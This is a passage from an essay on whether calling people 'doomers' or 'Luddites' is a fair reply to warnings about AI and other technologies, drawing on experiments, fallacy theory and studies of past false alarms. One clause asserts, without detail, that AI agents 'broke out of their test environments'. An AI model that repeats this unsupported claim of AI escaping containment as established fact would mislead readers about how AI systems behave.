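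People can also change their minds in a debate full of name-calling. In 2025 Ted Nordhaus explained why he had stopped being a "climate catastrophist". According to the summary in *Getting climate risk wrong* (Rice, 2025), he argued that expected warming had fallen from about 5°C to about 3°C, yet many scientists and campaigners had refused to become less gloomy. Rice, who had been arguing about this for more than a decade, doubted that "catastrophist" had ever described Nordhaus. To find out whether labels usually make such changes harder, researchers would have to record people's opinions before and after they were labeled.

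### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

One common complaint about "doomers" is that attention to extinction comes at the expense of harms such as bias and misinformation, a claim that can be tested without using the word. A 2023 *Nature* editorial implied as much when it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It also used a dismissive label, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial.

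Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

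The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
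|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six ratings fell. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The only statistically significant change was the 0.18-point rise in the first row. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

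The experiments are strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and they took place in the first half of 2024, long before AI agents broke out of their test environments.

The experiments also cannot show whether the complaint holds for governments. A participant can rate two dangers 8 out of 10 without choosing between them, but a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for deepfakes. Testing the complaint there would require examining how lawmakers, newspapers and research funders used their time and money as talk of extinction increased.

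## When a label is a fair reply to a warning

The experiments measured how labels and personal attacks affect an audience, which doesn't settle whether people should use them. One of the respectable reasons to answer a warning with a label is that nobody has time to examine every warning.

### Too many false alarms

Most predicted catastrophes do not happen. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor lists disasters that many people over the past century expected technology to cause, including nuclear winter, mass starvation and a world poisoned by industrial waste. He thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, usually without admitting they were wrong. He thinks the fear of AI follows the same pattern. A reader who ignores everyone called a doomer may therefore usually be right, and will save a lot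 of time.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the appeal of such rules in *Rock is Strong*, where he repeats Scott Alexander's story of a security guard. The guard's building is robbed once every decade or two, so any noise he hears is almost always the wind. If he stops checking, he will almost never be wrong, but he will miss the robbery he was hired to prevent.

Landau-Taylor also thinks people should judge each warning on its "technical merits" rather than ignore it, because technology's power to destroy does grow. His history includes an example of what a verdict of "false alarm" can leave out. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. European civilization survived, but bombers wrecked London and Dresden, and anyone who had dismissed Baldwin as a prophet of doom would have had less reason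 to build air-raid shelters.

### Names for groups

People who argue about a movement need a name for it, and a headline has room for only a word or two. Nearly every name for a group, including "environmentalist", covers people who disagree with one another, so "doomer" is not unusually flawed because it covers both Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

This is a good reason to use a short name when reporting who backed a bill, but a poor reason to use it as a reply to a warning. The people the name covers hold different views, and an argument against one view may not apply to the others.

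### The speaker's interests

Personal criticism is easier to defend when listeners cannot check a claim for themselves. Walton (2010) argues in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* that even an attack on a speaker's character, the abusive form of *ad hominem*, is often reasonable, as when a lawyer cross-examines a witness. The jury has to rely on the witness's word, so it has good reason to doubt a witness who has often lied.

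Walton suggests three questions for judging an attack on a speaker's character. Is there good evidence for the accusation? Does the speaker's character matter in this kind of discussion? And does the attacker reject the argument outright, or only give the speaker's word less weight?

In one of his examples, a parent tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies that the parent smokes. The child would be wrong to conclude that the argument is worthless, since the parent could produce good medical evidence. But he can reasonably doubt the parent's sincerity, and the parent might answer that nicotine is addictive. People who call Amodei a hypocrite for building AI while warning about it can likewise fairly ask whether he believes his own warning, but his answer will not show how dangerous AI is.

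According to Scientific American's *Character Attacks*, which summarizes a book by Walton, criticism of a person is fair when it is relevant to the conclusion. One example is Eliot Spitzer, a governor of New York who had campaigned against corruption. After a wiretap recorded him arranging to hire a prostitute, people could fairly question his ability to govern, but the scandal would have been a poor reason to reject his figures on the state budget.

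If the waterworks engineer says she has seen a chlorine sensor stick, the board has to rely on her honesty, so it matters that she could lose her night-shift pay. It matters much less if she hands over the maintenance log, because the board can then read it. Likewise, readers could not see what Jacob Coxon had seen inside Anthropic, so it was reasonable to ask how long he had worked there.

But Walton's defense covers specific, verifiable accusations, such as that someone lied or has a conflict of interest, and "Luddite" and "doomer" are not accusations of that kind. A critic who thinks a speaker is profiting from an alarm should say so and explain how.

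### What a label leaves unanswered

A label does not itself answer any part of a warning, but it can reasonably serve as shorthand for an answer given elsewhere if readers can find that answer and the new warning makes the same mistake. A columnist who has explained many times why a scare is groundless should not have to start again whenever somebody repeats it. By the 1980s, Paul Ehrlich's critics could have used a label to answer another of his forecasts of famine by a specific date.

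A label is also hard to refute because the person using it usually claims nothing definite. If the engineer lists all the software she has installed to prove she is not a Luddite, the manager can reply that she is still afraid of this program. He never said what would make someone a Luddite, so she can't prove him wrong.

### An invented example

Suppose people issue 100 warnings about new technologies, and 10 turn out to be right. Others call some of the people who issued the warnings alarmists. The table shows two possible outcomes.

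| | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: labeled | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Case A: not labeled | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Case B: labeled | 4 | 72 | About 5% |
| Case B: not labeled | 6 | 18 | 25% |

In case A, the critics label 80% of the right warnings and 80% of the wrong ones. A labeled warning has a 10% chance of being right, the same as any other warning, so a listener learns nothing from the label. The critics could truthfully boast that 90% of the people they called alarmists were wrong, but they would have done just as well by choosing people at random.

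In case B, they still label 80% of the wrong warnings but only 40% of the right ones. A labeled warning now has about a 5% chance of being right (4 out of 76), compared with 25% for an unlabeled one, so the label is informative.

To find out which case is closer to the truth for "doomer" or "Luddite", we would have to count how often people apply the word to warnings that prove right and how often to warnings that prove wrong. A list of failed prophets isn't enough because it leaves out the warnings that proved right.

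### When a 5% chance deserves an answer

Even in case B, it may be a mistake to ignore the labeled warnings. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, explains in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that if losing a flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, it is worth responding to as many as 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. The labeled warnings in case B include only 18 false alarms for each correct warning.

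Suppose that responding to a warning costs 1 unit and always prevents the harm if the warning is right. Responding to all 76 labeled warnings costs 76 units. Four of them are right, so if each harm would cost 100 units, the responses prevent 400 units of harm and are well worth it. If each harm would cost only 10 units, they prevent 40 units and are not worth it. Responding to the 24 unlabeled warnings, six of which are right, would still be worth it, since it would cost 24 units and prevent 60. An informative label can therefore be a good guide to which warnings deserve a response when the possible harm is moderate, but a bad guide when it is very large.

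A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that the shepherd's neighbors may have less to lose than he does. If a wolf attack is only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, they will stop coming while he still has good reason to shout. A company that would pay for a safety rule and a town that would suffer an accident can disagree about the rule in the same way, even if they agree on the odds of an accident.

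Answering a warning also usually takes less time and money than adopting the proposed remedy. The manager could read the maintenance log in an afternoon, but he would have to pay the night staff every month. A 5% chance that the engineer is right is ample reason to read the log, and what the manager learns may change that estimate before he has to decide about the staff.

One objection is that this reasoning would justify any alarm. If a 5% chance of poisoning a town deserves an afternoon of attention, a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world might seem to deserve a lifetime of it, and anyone can invent a bigger disaster.

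But the 5% in the example came from counting how often labeled warnings were right, so it doesn't apply to an invented disaster. If people learned that frightening stories always got a response, they would tell more of them, and a smaller share would be right. A warning that doesn't explain how the harm would happen should also get a lower estimate than one that does. And remedies can do harm, which has to count against them.

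*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency, describes one such false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and committed $135 million to producing the vaccine. About 40 million people received it, but the epidemic never came, and the program caused some deaths.

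The 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all the losses from a similar pandemic, about a 3.5% chance of one would have justified spending the $135 million. That calculation leaves out the deaths on both sides. Hansen and Tickner think that, even in hindsight, mass vaccination was not obviously the wrong decision. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The warning could justify preparing without justifying an immediate attempt to vaccinate everyone.

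The objection still has some force when the probability is tiny and the possible harm is enormous, because the result then depends almost entirely on that probability, which nobody can estimate well. There is also no agreed rule for when to stop listening to such warnings.

### Which alarms people remember

The figure of 10 correct warnings in 100 was invented, and nobody knows the real one. People tend to remember the warnings that suit their argument. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, contained only cases in which people failed to act on a real danger. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received no suitable ones.

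Other people point to past false alarms. *The doomers were right* summarizes their argument before replying to it. In that summary, innovation has a long history of "would be doomsayers" who were wrong to fear television, coffee shops and machines that would put textile workers out of work. The last example is a poor one, because the power loom eventually ruined the handloom weavers.

A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed apocalypses and credits industry with solving the problem, but he reports that in the 1970s most wealthy countries required companies to install cleaner technology. Unless we know what would have happened without those rules, it is hard to say whether the warnings about pollution were wrong or helped prevent the harm.

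Two attempts to count false alarms reached nearly opposite results. Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) told a congressional committee in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* that they had found 26 past alarms similar to the one over climate change and that none of the forecasts had been correct. They recommended that the government stop funding climate research.

Armstrong and Green's list includes asbestos as a cause of lung disease and leaded gasoline as a cause of brain damage, and both dangers are real. It records Rachel Carson's warning as "DDT and cancer", which leaves out the harm to birds and fish, where her evidence was strongest. Armstrong and Green scored the cases themselves and called the findings preliminary. According to *The Global Warming Alarm*, an account of the same project, they started with 71 suggested cases and kept those that met their criteria,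 so the choice of cases could also have affected the result.

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had done research on radon, criticized the scoring. Forecasts scored 1 if they were accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if the effect went in the opposite direction. The warning that radon in homes causes lung cancer scored −1, which would mean that radon saves lives. Gelman wrote that, as far as he knew, experts still believed radon caused several thousand cancers a year in the United States.

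Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms or excessive regulation, and checked each against later scientific reviews.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
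| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. The number is low partly because an alarm counted as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence showed with high confidence that the danger did not exist. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but that fear does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks.

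"Real risk" is also a fairly low standard. Acid rain meets it because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, though most forests were not known to be affected. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

Both studies cover acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, radon, secondhand smoke and mercury in fish. Armstrong and colleagues count all five as incorrect forecasts, while Hansen and Tickner classify them as real risks. Even with a complete list of past warnings, people could therefore still disagree about what makes a warning right.

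Still, the 88 cases are some of the best available evidence about dismissed warnings. Nearly a third proved to be real risks, far more than in the invented example. The share may differ for warnings from people called "doomers" or "Luddites", because the cases were mostly about health and pollution and were well known enough for critics to write about them.

### Making a label informative

A label is more useful if the person using it defines it. A writer could define "doomer" as someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 80%. Readers could then check whether a researcher fits the definition, and a researcher whose estimate is 10% could show that she doesn't.

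A record of the speaker's predictions also helps. Grace wants people to collect and score such records instead of denouncing every warning that doesn't come true. The score has to reflect how likely the speaker said each danger was. Suppose the engineer gives 40 unrelated warnings and puts the chance of each harm at 10%. If four of the harms occur, her estimates were good, even though the other 36 didn't happen. If none of the first ten occurs, that is weak evidence against her, because it would happen about 35% of the time even if her estimates were right. If none of the 40 occurs, her colleagues can reasonably call her an alarmist, because that would happen only about 1.5% of the time if her estimates were right.

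Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Suppose one person says an action has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, another says it has none, and a listener thinks they are equally likely to be right. After three such actions without a disaster, the listener should still give the first person a 48.5% chance of being right. If that person had said 98%, a single action without a disaster would reduce their chance of being right to about 2%.

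Some dangers also grow with each step. In Alexander's example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may be unsafe, then 250, then 500. The patient takes each dose without harm, laughs at the doctor and dies after taking 1,000. The doctor had said only that the doses might be unsafe, so his three earlier warnings were not failed predictions. Alexander thinks the same is true of warnings about increasingly powerful AI. He contrasts the doctor with an imaginary "Penny Panic", who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. The risk does not automatically rise with each election, so listeners should trust her less each time she is wrong.

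Predictions without dates or probabilities are hard to score. Landau-Taylor observes that careful writers on catastrophe often describe only what could happen, so nobody can prove them wrong. A reader can fairly refuse to credit such writers with accuracy, though their arguments may still be worth examining.

Finally, the person using the label can give an argument against the warning itself. The manager might tell the board that none of the engineer's last 40 warnings came true, although she had given each a 10% chance, and that the pump cannot deliver a harmful dose of chlorine. If he then called her an alarmist, the board would know what he meant and could check her record and test the pump.
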